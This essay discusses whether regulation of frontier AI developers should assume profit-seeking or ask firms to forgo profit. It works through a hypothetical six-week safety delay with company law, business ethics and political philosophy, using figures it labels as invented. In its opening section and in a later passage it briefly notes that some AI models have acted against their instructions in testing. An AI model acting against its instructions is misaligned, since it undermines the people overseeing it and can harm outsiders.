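# Should the regulation of AI developers assume self-interest or demand the sacrifice of profit?

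## What it means for a safety rule to demand a sacrifice

A frontier developer is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models write text and computer code, and increasingly carry out long tasks with little supervision. The same abilities could help someone break into computer networks or make a biological weapon, and some models have acted against their instructions in testing. Developers therefore test models before releasing them, and lawmakers have begun to write rules for that testing. Such a rule can make obedience the profitable choice, for instance through heavy fines, or it can depend on the company giving up money it could have made. People who agree that AI needs safety rules still disagree about how far to rely on the second kind, and whether it is fair to ask this of a business.

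Suppose a developer has finished a model that behaved well in most safety test runs but oddly in a few, and the testers cannot tell whether the odd runs matter. Six more weeks of work would probably settle the question, but the company would lose revenue and perhaps its lead over its rivals.

This is close to real life. In NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School described nearly the same dispute, over whether a company's very advanced model is safe enough or whether to "hold off for a couple of months to do extra tests". In September 2026 OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to the company's head of safety systems (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Inconclusive tests may also become more common. Anthropic warned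 investors that its models' abilities might grow faster than its capacity to develop and validate safety measures (*Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*).

### How six weeks cost a developer money

Developers earn most of their money by selling access to their models. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, mostly from subscriptions and usage charges (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026, *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement*). The larger part comes from usage charges, under which customers pay according to how much work they give the model, which the company calls "pay-for-intelligence" (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO prospectus*). Many of these customers have no long-term contract and can leave whenever a rival offers something better.

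Customers mostly pay for the newest model. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* cites the company's prospectus (the document a company must give investors before it sells them shares), which shows that more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old. If a model sells well for about 26 weeks, and a rival's next release ends that period, then launching six weeks late loses nearly a quarter of it. This probably overstates the loss, because some of the 80 percent must come from customers who moved from an old version of Claude, Anthropic's model, to a new one, and they would have kept paying for the old one a little longer.

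Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or nearly $8 billion every six weeks, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. A six-week delay puts only part of that revenue at risk because the older models continue to sell, but a customer who leaves during the delay may stay away for much longer.

A developer that holds a model back sells it into a cheaper market, because prices fall in the meantime. Hürriyet Daily News cites an estimate by the research firm Morningstar that the price of processing a fixed amount of text, at a fixed level of performance, dropped from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents. The developer also still has to pay for computing power while it waits. *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, in The Indian Express, reports that computing power took 55 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first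 half of 2026, and that the company has to book much of this computing power years ahead, before it knows what customers will use.

Delaying a model can also reduce a developer's lead over its competitors. In an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called a six-week delay "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that models anyone can download trail closed, paid ones by about four months on average, and six weeks is more than a third of that gap. A lead also helps a developer stay ahead, because developers now use each model to help build the next. A company that delays only the public release loses sales but can still use the model for research. If it also keeps the model from its own researchers,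 its research slows too.

How much a developer sacrifices by following a safety rule depends on its position relative to competitors. Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model for months in 2026, and Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told NPR that it did so "at a moment when they felt they were leading the pack". A company two months ahead can wait six weeks to release a model and still be first, but if a company is level with its competitors, the same delay may determine which model its customers build their products on.

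### Two baselines

The statement that a safety rule "costs" a developer money can mean two different things, and the debate often runs them together.

Suppose a law orders the developer to wait six weeks before releasing a model, and the wait costs it $1 billion. This loss, measured against a world without the law, is the cost of compliance. Now suppose the developer expects that releasing the model anyway would cost it $2 billion in penalties, after allowing for the chance of escaping them. Waiting then leaves it $1 billion better off than breaking the law would. The developer may resent the law and lobby against it, but it gives up nothing by obeying, because once the law is in force, releasing early is no longer the more profitable choice. Obeying for this reason is self-interested compliance.

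If the same law is weakly enforced, and the developer expects a breach to cost only $200 million, complying still costs $1 billion. A developer that complies therefore sacrifices $800 million of profit that it could have kept by breaking the law. So a law can demand a sacrifice that no lawmaker intended, just because the inspectors have too few staff.

Companies' own remarks show how easily the cost of safety compared with carelessness gets confused with the cost of being more careful than competitors. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in September 2026 that safety work and monitoring "have significant costs" and that slowing down would be worth it. He was comparing careful development with careless development, and any rule worth having would cost something on that comparison. Anthropic's prospectus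 contains a narrower complaint, that its safety measures could slow it down "relative to competitors that do not adopt similar constraints". Most of that cost would disappear if the competitors had to adopt the constraints too. The two statements therefore don't show, on their own, that safety rules depend on firms being willing to sacrifice profit.

### Four ways to arrange the delay

The arrangement determines who bears the cost of the six-week wait and what makes the developer accept it. In an invented breakdown of the $1 billion, $400 million is sales that nobody makes if every developer waits, and $600 million is business that moves to rivals if only one developer waits. The example also assumes that a developer takes $600 million from the others if it releases while they wait.

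| Arrangement | Who bears the cost | What enforces the delay | Sacrifice of profit in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral commitment | The developer alone | Its own managers, staff and reputation | $1 billion |
| Conditional commitment | Every developer that joins | The prospect that rivals will stop waiting too | $400 million to $1 billion |
| Enforced rule for every developer | Every developer | Inspection and penalties | None, if a breach costs more than $1 billion in expected penalties |
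| Rule whose cost the state pays | Taxpayers | Loss of the payment | None, if the payment is at least $1 billion |

A unilateral commitment is a developer's promise to restrain itself whatever its rivals do. On the day of Anthropic's stock-market debut in November 2026, Amodei promised that the company would pace its work, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe, and it soon afterwards delayed training its next model by six weeks. Under such a promise, the developer in the example waits alone and loses the full $1 billion. Little outside the company compels Anthropic to keep the promise. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh stockholders' money against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects, as its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out. This duty allows the board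 to choose a delay but does not require it to.

The loss from a delay may be smaller than it looks. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which careful practices attract good recruits, and sometimes customers, until rivals copy the practices. Whatever a delay earns back this way reduces the sacrifice, and a delay that earned back everything would be a good investment. Amodei also writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or much of its commercial lead, so he does not claim that careful practices always pay for themselves. He is a chief executive describing his own company, and he gives no figures.

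A conditional commitment holds only if rivals restrain themselves too. Mowshowitz read Anthropic's prospectus as committing the company to let outside evaluators work inside it whatever others did, but to slow the frontier only together with the industry. When everyone waits, the six weeks cost each developer $400 million instead of $1 billion. But the incentive to cheat does not shrink in proportion. A developer that quietly releases while the others wait recovers its $400 million and takes $600 million from them. If the others notice at once and release as well, it still recovers the $400 million. Waiting therefore costs less under a conditional commitment, but releasing remains more profitable unless the developers also gain something from waiting together, such as avoiding an accident that would hurt them all.

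Such pacts may also break competition law, which restricts agreements between rivals to hold back products. Amodei proposed that the government grant waivers. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, objected that a small group of commercially aligned companies should not write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver".

If a rule is enforced on every developer, rivals can rely on inspectors and penalties instead of trusting each other. The six weeks still cost each company $400 million compared with having no rule. Breaking the rule would gain a company $1 billion, so even one with no interest in safety will wait if the expected penalty exceeds that amount. If the expected penalty is only $300 million, the rule demands a $700 million sacrifice from everyone who obeys it. Covering every developer is also difficult, because a national law leaves foreign rivals free to take some of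 the $600 million. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told the Associated Press that the cooperation between companies and countries that a slowdown requires is "highly unrealistic" at present.

The state could instead pay for the delay. Reimbursing each developer's $400 million would bring the cost of compliance to zero, but a developer that turned down the money and released early would still come out $600 million ahead of one that waited. To remove the sacrifice, the state would have to offer each company the full $1 billion or combine a smaller payment with a penalty. It would also have to find out what the delay costs, and the people who know have strong reason to exaggerate. Developers have suggested milder versions of this idea. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei called for laws that bind AI companies "or otherwise incentivize R&D" on keeping models under control. Lockwood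 reproduces the passage in *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*.

### The two positions

On one view, a safety rule should work even if every firm it covers cares only about profit. Holding this view does not require a low opinion of the people who run AI companies, because owners and managers change, and lawmakers cannot tell in advance which companies will behave well or for how long. Tallarita expects that when a listed company makes a safety decision that hurts profits, its share price will react and investors will press it to reconsider. Competition makes this worse, because a rule that relies on conscience lets less scrupulous firms take money and customers from those that comply. Amodei, whose company makes unilateral promises, accepts much of this. He wrote in the January essay that the intensity of the commercial race will make it harder to focus on the risks, and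 that "the only solution is legislation". By November he was arguing that voluntary commitments are not enough and that enforceable standards must cover the whole frontier industry, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*.

The opposing view is that payments and penalties cannot secure every kind of safety, so firms must be asked to give something up. A law can order a developer to run tests and to stop if the model fails them. It is much harder to write a law for inconclusive tests, when the decision depends on how worried the people who trained the model ought to be. Penalties and payments work only if someone outside the company can recognise a breach or tell whether the state got what it paid for. Gadinis said of the developers that they "know better than anyone their models", to the extent that anyone understands them. If he is right, then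 at some point in the six-week decision someone inside the company has to choose the less profitable option when the more profitable one would have passed inspection. People who hold this view can also want strict laws, but they claim that some dangers will remain that the laws don't cover.

Supporters of incentives reply that developers should give outside evaluators the same access as employees, as Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to do. These evaluators would see much that an ordinary inspector misses. Whether that is enough depends partly on the science of testing. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, told the Associated Press that regulation will be weaker without scientifically valid ways to measure these systems. Better measurement would give penalties and payments more influence on decisions like the one about the six weeks and leave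 less to conscience, though nobody yet knows how much less.

The dispute leaves three questions open. Is it realistic to expect a company in a close race to give up money it could keep? Is it fair to ask this, or does the six-week delay go beyond a firm's duty (philosophers call such acts supererogatory)? And how much safety can incentives alone achieve if every developer does only what is profitable?

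## The ethical argument about duty, generosity and profit

Whether it is fair to ask a developer for the six-week delay depends on what releasing the model early would amount to. If the developer would only be passing up a chance to do good, waiting is generous, and nobody can complain when it declines. If it would be putting strangers in danger, it owes them the delay, and lost revenue is a much weaker excuse for refusing. Most of the philosophical argument is about which description is right and how competition affects the answer.

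### Acts beyond duty

Moral philosophers used to sort actions into those we must do, those we must not do, and those that are neither. In "Saints and Heroes" (1958), the philosopher J. O. Urmson pointed out that this leaves no place for a soldier who throws himself on a live grenade to save others. The act is admirable, but nobody would have blamed him for staying where he was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supererogation* (2002) credits Urmson with opening the modern discussion of such acts and describes them as "good to do but not bad not to do".

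Philosophers disagree about whether any acts are good but not required. Some hold that we must always do the best act available. On that view, a developer must accept any delay that does more good than harm, however much profit it loses. Others think some good acts would be duties if they didn't demand so much sacrifice. John Rawls wrote that such acts would normally be required "were it not for the loss or risk involved for the agent himself". A third group thinks there was never a duty to be excused from, because part of the value of a gift is that the giver was free to keep it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds no decisive argument for any of these views.

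This matters for regulation because, according to the same entry, forcing someone to perform a supererogatory act would be absurd, even if the act would do enormous good. If a safety delay is a gift, a law ordering it looks like compulsory generosity, though this objection may not be decisive, since governments do tax people to pay for good works. If the delay is part of a duty not to endanger others, a law ordering it is as ordinary as a speed limit.

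It is also unclear whether a company can be generous. The encyclopedia describes it as doubtful that governments and courts can act supererogatorily, because they are impersonal institutions with no altruistic intentions. Companies seem similar. When a company forgoes profit, it gives up money that belongs to shareholders, most of whom had no say. But an institution can owe a debt or a duty of care without having feelings about it. So if companies can't be generous, anyone who asks them to forgo profit has to show that they have a duty to do so.

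Urmson later regretted bringing the term into moral philosophy. In 1988 he wrote that it lumps together heroism, politeness and self-denial, which have little in common. The soldier who falls on a grenade is a poor model for a software company's six-week delay because he, unlike the company, did not create the danger.

### Withholding a benefit and imposing a risk

Suppose a developer has a tool that would help hospitals find weaknesses in their computer systems, and it declines to give the tool away. The hospitals are no worse off than before. Now suppose it sells a model that occasionally helps criminals break into those systems. The patients face a new danger that they never agreed to, and most of them will never buy anything from the company. Giving the tool away and withholding the model would both cost the developer money, but the patients can say that the company did something to them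 only if it sells the model.

Rawls excused people from the duty to help others in need when helping would mean too great a loss to themselves. He listed the duty not to harm others without this exception, and most people's intuitions seem to agree with him. A factory that stops pouring waste into a river loses money, but the people downstream don't owe it thanks. Similarly, a developer that holds back a dangerous model sacrifices profit, but it isn't being generous.

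The obvious objection is that a strict rule against imposing risk without consent would forbid driving, because every driver slightly endangers pedestrians who never agreed to it. We ask drivers to take precautions in proportion to the danger, and we accept the remaining risk partly because nearly everyone benefits from the roads. A developer can say that nearly everyone will benefit from AI too, so a release isn't wrong just because something might go wrong. But the developer still has to take precautions, just as a driver who hears an odd noise from her brakes has to have them checked, even if she is late and the brakes are probably fine.

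The six-week case is close to this. The odd test runs give the developer a reason to investigate, though they don't show that the model is dangerous. How strong that reason is depends on odds that nobody knows, so the following figures are invented. Suppose skipping the tests adds some chance of an accident that costs outsiders $500 billion. Waiting costs the developer $1 billion, so even a developer that treated the outsiders' losses as its own would release if the added chance were below 1 in 500. But $600 million of that is business that would move to rivals, which isn't a loss to society. Counting only the other $400 million, waiting is better for society whenever the added chance is above 1 in 1,250. (Customers may value having the model early by more than they pay for it, which would make waiting harder to justify.) If the added chance is between those two figures, a developer could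 take full account of the harm and still release the model when society would be better off if it waited.

Many philosophers would say that this arithmetic is already too favourable to the developer, because it lets one group's gains offset another group's danger. On their view, the hospital patients could object to release even if its total benefits outweighed its risks.

A developer may also reply that the criminal does the harm, not the company. The criminal's role does reduce the company's share of the blame, but a pharmacist who sells poison without asking questions is still partly to blame for a poisoning. And when a model causes harm by acting against its instructions, there may be no criminal to blame.

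Specialists seem to think that this responsibility falls mainly on developers. *Unmitigated?* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which researchers question a panel of experts over several rounds. The panel rated the responsibility of specialised AI developers at an average of 4.7 for weapons and cyberattacks and 4.8 for the capability and robustness of AI systems, both labelled "primary" in the study. It rated their responsibility for environmental harm at 4.1, or "high". A survey can't settle a moral question, and responsibility for a risk could mean several things, but the panel evidently didn't regard careful work on these dangers as a favour to the public.

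A person's duties also depend on their role. Firefighters who run into a burning house risk their lives, but that is their job, and the Stanford Encyclopedia contrasts them with a bystander who follows them in. Developers chose their line of work, and some have also made promises about how they will do it. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have each publicly committed to safe and responsible development. They have a duty to keep these promises even though they made them voluntarily. But the promises are vague. OpenAI's charter says the company's mission is to ensure that highly capable AI "benefits all of humanity", which gives little guidance on whether to wait six weeks.

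Plenty of safety work would still go beyond a developer's duty. Examples include delaying a model that passed every test cleanly, giving safety research to competitors, and paying to protect hospitals against other companies' models.

### What a business owes to outsiders

The economist Milton Friedman gave the best-known argument against managers acting on moral views of this kind. In *A Friedman doctrine* (1970), he argued that a manager works for the shareholders. If he spends their money on social causes, he is in effect taxing them and deciding how to spend the tax, though nobody elected him. Shareholders who want to support a cause can use their own money.

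This is a good argument against corporate charity but a weaker one against safety delays. Friedman wanted managers to make as much money as possible within the basic rules of society, which for him included both law and ethical custom. Elrick and Thies quote his earlier version, from 1962, which requires competition "without deception or fraud". So even a manager who follows Friedman can't hide the odd test runs from customers. And if ethical custom forbids endangering strangers without taking precautions, as it surely does in most industries, the manager can't rush the release either.

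Shareholders also can't always undo a company's harm with their own money. Hart and Zingales, in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, consider companies whose harm to outsiders can't be fully separated from what they produce. A shareholder who wanted the company to support a museum can donate to the museum directly, but can't use their own money to recall a dangerous model once people have copied it. Hart and Zingales conclude that a company should follow its investors' preferences, including moral ones, and that shareholders could vote on its policies. This would make the six-week delay legitimate if most shareholders wanted it, but it wouldn't help the hospital patients if most shareholders didn't want the delay.

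Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel, two American scholars of law and economics, took a much harder line in *Antitrust Suits by Targets of Tender Offers* (1982). They denied that managers may pursue their own idea of the public interest at investors' expense, and they treated the penalty for breaking a regulation as a measure of how much lawmakers want companies to give up to comply. They concluded that managers "not only may but also should violate the rules when it is profitable". Their argument excludes acts that are wrong in themselves, not only because a law forbids them.

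This reasoning makes sense, but only if the expected penalty matches the harm. If a delivery company parks illegally for two minutes and pays the ticket, probably no one should mind. But in the example of the weakly enforced law, nobody decided that the danger was worth only $200 million. Knowingly exposing people to serious danger is also arguably wrong in itself, in which case Easterbrook and Fischel's own exception covers it.

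The philosopher Joseph Heath asks more of managers than Friedman does, but he doesn't ask them to be charitable. He argues that society lets companies pursue profit because, under the right conditions, competition leads to a Pareto-efficient result, meaning that nobody could be made better off without making someone else worse off. The conditions include companies bearing the costs they create and buyers knowing what they are buying. Economists call it a market failure when these conditions don't hold, and Heath thinks managers must not use such failures to make money. *The Implicit Morality of the Market and Joseph Heath's Market Failures Approach* (Cohen and Peterson, 2019) summarises his business ethics as regulation plus "beyond-compliance norms", duties that go further than the law.

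On Heath's view, a developer may take $600 million from its rivals by building a better model, but not by skipping tests, because then it profits from a danger that other people bear and know nothing about. Such a danger is an externality, a cost that falls on someone outside the deal, and externalities are a textbook market failure. Developers can't easily deny that this one exists. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's own framework, in which the developer writes that AI development could bring "serious negative externalities on society", including catastrophic risks.

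Heath's critics mostly object to the move from perfect markets to real ones. Steinberg (2017), in *The Inapplicability of the Market-Failures Approach in a Non-Ideal World*, argues that the approach gives managers no usable guidance when markets are imperfect. Economists have long known that when several conditions for a perfect market fail, repairing one of them can make things worse. For instance, if a careful developer slows down and its rivals don't, customers may end up using more dangerous models. Endörfer and Larue (2024), in *What's the Point of Efficiency?*, argue that the approach is either too demanding or not demanding enough in real conditions, and that it fails to rule out serious harms even in ideal ones. They also argue that markets wouldn't tend towards efficiency if managers stopped exploiting market failures but everyone else continued to.

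These seem like good objections to basing all of business ethics on efficiency, but they do less to weaken the rule against profiting from other people's danger. A developer has a reason not to endanger hospital patients whether or not the market as a whole is efficient.

### What company law permits

Directors sometimes say that the law leaves them no choice but to maximise profit. The classic American authority for this view is Dodge v. Ford (1919), in which Michigan's supreme court ruled that Henry Ford couldn't withhold dividends just to make cars cheaper for the public. Davis writes in *Discretion of Corporate Management To Do Good* that the decision reflected mainstream legal doctrine for decades.

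*Sacrificing Corporate Profits in the Public Interest* (Elhauge, 2005) argues that managers may legally sacrifice profit for the public interest, contrary to the mainstream view. Elhauge imagines a timber company that could legally make more money by clear-cutting its forests, which most people think irresponsible, and says that its managers may refuse. No state had a statute making profit a corporation's only purpose, and thirty states expressly let managers consider employees, customers or the wider community. The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges whose summaries of the law are influential, says that a company may take ethical considerations into account even when this doesn't increase its profit. Delaware, where most big American corporations are registered, has no statute like those of the thirty states, but its supreme court upheld a $50 million corporate gift for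 a museum without any evidence that the gift would pay off.

Under the business judgment rule, courts also rarely second-guess directors' honest business decisions, mainly because judges are bad at working out what will be profitable in the long run. Donohue writes in *Comment on Elhauge* that a well-advised manager can protect "virtually any business decision" by using the right words. The board can easily defend the six-week delay by saying that an accident would destroy customers' trust, which might well be true.

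Elhauge thinks that this freedom is useful as well as legal. Laws can't forbid every harmful act without also forbidding many good ones, so conscience and the fear of disgrace have to prevent some of the harm. They restrain the owner of a corner shop fairly well, but they work badly on the shareholders of a large company, who don't know what it is doing, rarely get blamed for it, and can't change much by selling their shares. Managers know what the company is doing and have to face their staff and neighbours. A legal duty to maximise profit would give control to whichever shareholder cared least about the harm.

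Elhauge cites a study by Alexander and Cohen as evidence that companies break the law more when people insulated from blame have more influence. Managers owned 4.17 percent of the median company with a criminal conviction, and 8.38 percent of the median company without one. Outside directors dominated 52 percent of the convicted companies' boards and 37 percent of the others. This evidence is suggestive at best. Alexander and Cohen instead read their results as a sign that managers with little stake in a company supervise it less carefully, and the data only covers crimes that were caught.

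Easterbrook and Fischel's advice is also contrary to American law. Directors who knowingly break the law breach a duty to their own company, even if the company profits, and must pay any damages themselves. In the weakly enforced example, the company stands to gain $800 million by releasing early, but its directors have a personal reason not to. How much this deters them depends on how likely a shareholder is to find out and sue.

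The freedom Elhauge describes has limits, however. Directors may forgo profit but are never obliged to, and they largely lose this freedom when they sell control of the company, because then they must get the best price. The freedom may also have narrowed somewhat since 2005. In eBay v. Newmark (2010), a Delaware judge held that the directors of craigslist, having chosen to run a for-profit corporation, had to promote its value for the stockholders. Other scholars have argued that the discretion to help outsiders is illusory. Elhauge replied in *The Inevitability and Desirability of the Corporate Discretion to Advance Stakeholder Interests* (2021) that it is inevitable.

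A public benefit corporation such as Anthropic avoids most of this dispute, because its directors must weigh stockholders' money against other interests. Friedman's complaint about taxing stockholders is also somewhat weaker, since investors knew the terms when they bought the shares. But under Delaware's statute only stockholders can sue over how directors balance these interests, so the hospital patients have no way to insist on a delay.

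So a developer that releases early usually can't blame company law, but it might still blame its competitors in one of three common ways.

### "A less careful rival would do it instead"

Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. If we wait, a less careful rival will soon release a model that is at least as dangerous.
2. In that case our waiting makes nobody safer.
3. A company has no duty to do something costly that makes nobody safer.
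4. So we have no duty to wait.

Philosophers use the term replaceability when discussing the argument that holding back a model achieves little if a rival will release one anyway. Anthropic relied on a version of this argument in 2026 when it revised its promise to pause. The strength of the argument depends a lot on the type of danger. A criminal who wants help with a cyberattack needs only one capable model, so if a rival's model is already on sale, a second may add little danger. Accidents are different, because each model can go wrong in its own way. Two models that each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster are together nearly twice as likely to cause one as a single model. Timing also matters, because if the rival is six weeks behind, waiting gives hospitals six more weeks to repair their systems.

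The claim that waiting makes nobody safer is therefore often false, and the claim that there is no duty in such cases is doubtful. A contract killer can't defend himself by saying that the client could have hired someone else. Most people think it matters who does the harm, not just how much harm there is in total.

The argument is strongest when a developer's presence makes things safer. If customers would otherwise use a more dangerous model, holding back a safer one could cause harm. This may justify a careful company in building frontier models at all. It helps less with the six weeks, because the company hasn't finished the tests and doesn't yet know that its own model is safer. Every developer can also tell itself that its rivals are the careless ones, though not every developer can be right about this.

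### "Competition makes it impossible"

1. A company can only have a duty to do what it is able to do.
2. In a close race, no company is able to delay on its own.
3. So no company has a duty to delay on its own.

Philosophers call the first premise "ought implies can", and few of them would deny it for duties. But the argument uses "able" in two senses. A company with no staff capable of running the tests is unable to run them, while a company that would lose $1 billion by waiting is able to wait but unwilling to. Anthropic, for example, restricted access to Mythos for months and has stayed in business.

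A weaker company might not survive the loss, so "can't" would mean "can't without going out of business". Even then, it isn't clear that the duty goes away. If a restaurant can't afford to keep its kitchen clean, we expect it to close. Developers have also brought some of the pressure on themselves, for instance by booking computing power years ahead.

The argument works better as advice to lawmakers. The older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry observes that duties we expect of everyone presuppose that people in general can meet them, while ideals don't. A rule that only the market leader could obey without going bankrupt would be a bad rule for the industry. And if a manager tried to wait, investors might replace her with someone who wouldn't. Both are reasons to make every developer wait.

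### "No one need do more than a fair share"

1. Making AI safe is a task that all developers share.
2. Nobody has to give more to a shared task than they would if everyone did their part.
3. If everyone waited, it would cost us $400 million. Waiting alone costs us $1 billion.
4. So we don't have to wait alone for the full six weeks.

The second premise comes from the philosopher Liam Murphy, who defended it in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000). Murphy asked how much well-off people owe to those in need when most others give little or nothing. He thought it unfair for one person's duty to grow because others neglect theirs.

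Murphy's principle is less lenient than companies might hope, because everyone must still do their own share. The developer has a duty to wait until the delay has cost it $400 million, which takes about two and a half weeks if the losses build up evenly.

But Murphy's principle is about helping, and it doesn't fit well with a duty not to endanger people. If nine factories are poisoning a river, the tenth still may not poison it, even a little. Its duty to the people downstream isn't a share of a larger project that the other nine have abandoned. The argument therefore works for safety tasks like paying for the science of testing, or protecting the public from other companies' models, where one developer could otherwise end up paying for everybody. It mostly fails when the danger comes from the developer's own model.

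### Fairness to careful companies, and duties before laws

Even if none of the excuses works and the developer has to wait, there is something unfair about the outcome, because the company that behaves well loses money to those that don't. Hughes, in *Breaking the Law Under Competitive Pressure*, finds the same problem even where a law exists. He suggests that the burden of obeying it is arguably unfair to a business when compliance is expensive, competition is tight, and rivals break the law without being punished or treat light penalties as a cost of doing business. Thomas Hobbes raised the same worry in the seventeenth century, when he wrote that a man who kept his promises when nobody else did would make himself a prey to others.

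I think the careful developer can fairly make this complaint against its rivals, and against a government that lets them get away with it, but not against the hospital patients, who did nothing to cause the problem. So the unfairness gives the developer a strong claim to a law that binds everyone, and perhaps to some compensation, but it doesn't justify putting the patients at risk in the meantime.

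A company can have duties that no law sets out, though some people in business would disagree and say that companies should wait to be told. A company that invents a new poison and pours it into a river does wrong even before any law covers the substance. Lawmakers usually ban things because they were already harmful.

AI developers may also have a duty concerning the law itself. *Henderson on Business Ethics* (2013) reproduces an argument by the economist Rebecca Henderson and a co-author about rules that few people understand, such as some accounting standards. Managers could easily shape these rules to suit themselves, because they know things outsiders don't and meet little political opposition. Henderson and her co-author argue that managers should instead support rules that keep the market legitimate, even if this reduces profit. Safety testing looks similar, if Gadinis is right that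 developers know their models better than anyone. A developer would then have to tell lawmakers about its odd test runs, even if the resulting law costs it money.

None of this shows that companies will do what they ought to. Leo Strine, then a senior Delaware judge, wrote in *Our Continuing Struggle with the Idea That For-Profit Corporations Seek Profit* (2012) that he was perplexed by the public's continuing dismay when for-profit companies cause harm in pursuit of profit. Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, praises the seriousness of the "constitution" that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, but sees little reason in history to believe that corporate ethics "survive contact with quarterly earnings reports". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that competition may lead developers to release systems they have found to be dangerous, and calls for outside accountability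 that makes safety violations costly. A lawmaker can agree that the developer owes the public six weeks and still want a penalty large enough to deter a company that doesn't care.

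## The argument for writing rules for the self-interested

A lawmaker can want that penalty without believing that dishonest people run the AI companies. The advice to write rules for selfish people is centuries old, and most of those who gave it thought that many people were honest.

### Knaves, angels and the bad man

The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741), repeated a maxim from earlier political writers that whoever designs a government should suppose every man to be a knave who acts only from private interest. Hume found it strange that a maxim could be "true in politics" and yet "false in fact", and explained it by how people behave in groups. Honour restrains a man acting alone, he argued, but a man who serves his party's interest can count on its approval and soon learns to despise its critics. An assembly also decides by majority, so if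 self-interest sways most of its members, the honest ones cannot change its decisions.

Both points apply to companies. Elhauge hoped that managers would feel shame in front of their staff, but the staff may applaud an early release, especially if they own shares. Two worried directors on a board of nine also don't have the votes to delay a release.

Unlike his maxim, though, Hume's own example does not rely on self-interest alone. He asked why the House of Commons, which controlled the money, had not seized all the power. He answered that the crown had well-paid offices to hand out and members wanted them, but he added that the crown prevailed with help from "the honest and disinterested part of the house".

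James Madison, in *The Federalist 51* (1788), defended the proposed American constitution on similar grounds. "If men were angels, no government would be necessary," he wrote, and his remedy was to give the officials in each branch both the power and a personal motive to resist the others. He called this "supplying by opposite and rival interests, the defect of better motives", and saw it in private affairs as well as public ones. An AI regulator could copy him by paying outside testers for each fault they find. Competition between developers doesn't keep them careful by itself, because a company usually responds to a rival's careless release by rushing out its own. It would help more if companies gained from exposing each other's breaches.

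The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, in *The Path of the Law* (1897), advised anyone studying law to look at it as a "bad man" would, caring only about what the courts will do to him. Holmes asked what difference such a man would see between a fine and a tax of the same amount. Easterbrook and Fischel's advice to break rules when doing so is profitable applies the bad man's reasoning to companies. Holmes was teaching people to predict courts, and he denied being cynical. David Luban, in *The Bad Man and the Good Lawyer* (1997), argues that a taste for radical rhetoric led Holmes to overstate his conclusions. Imagining how a bad man would respond is therefore a useful test for a draft rule, but Holmes gives no reason to think that most companies resemble the bad man.

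### Why the two mistakes are unequal

These arguments don't fully explain why a lawmaker should plan for worse people than she expects to meet. The economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan give a reason in *Modeling the Individual for Constitutional Analysis*, a chapter of their book *The Reason of Rules*. They imagine someone hiring a builder. She asks about his reputation first and wouldn't hire him if she thought he was a cheat. Her lawyer still drafts the contract as if he were one, because the contract is there to protect her if he cheats.

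In their other example, half of all monopolists charge the price that maximizes their profit, and half charge the competitive price. The average overcharge is then half that of the greedy firms. But the loss to society grows with the square of the overcharge, so if every firm overcharged by the average amount, the total harm would be a quarter of what it would be if all were greedy. The actual mix does half as much harm as all-greedy firms would, so a planner who treated every firm as average would miss half of the damage.

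Safety testing may well follow the same pattern. The first weeks of testing probably catch the worst faults, so a developer that skips one week of six does little harm and one that skips all six does a great deal. In that case a careless company adds more danger than an unusually careful one removes, and a rule that suits the average company is too lax.

Trusting a careless developer can cost far more than inspecting an honest one, as some invented figures show. Suppose that inspecting a developer's testing costs $50 million, and that a careless developer, left uninspected, adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident costing outsiders $500 billion. Trusting the careless developer then costs $500 million on average, while inspecting an honest one wastes $50 million. If inspections work, they are worth their cost whenever the chance that a developer is careless is above 1 in 10. A regulator who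 is 85 percent sure that a company is honest should still inspect it, so the company has no reason to take offence at an inspection.

An expensive rule is harder to justify. If the law delays every model by six weeks, whatever the tests show, each delay costs society $400 million and achieves nothing where the developer would have been careful anyway. On the same figures, the rule is worthwhile only if the chance of carelessness is above 80 percent. Brennan and Buchanan accept that strict rules have this drawback. A constitutional ban on budget deficits, for example, would sometimes stop a well-meaning government from steadying the economy. The argument from unequal errors is therefore strong for inspections and much weaker for blanket restrictions.

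The law professor Lewis Kornhauser objects that nothing justifies assuming rational self-interest when predicting how people will behave under a constitution. But Brennan and Buchanan call the assumption a "useful fiction" for comparing rules and don't claim that it is accurate. They concede that such comparisons matter less if people are mostly kind.

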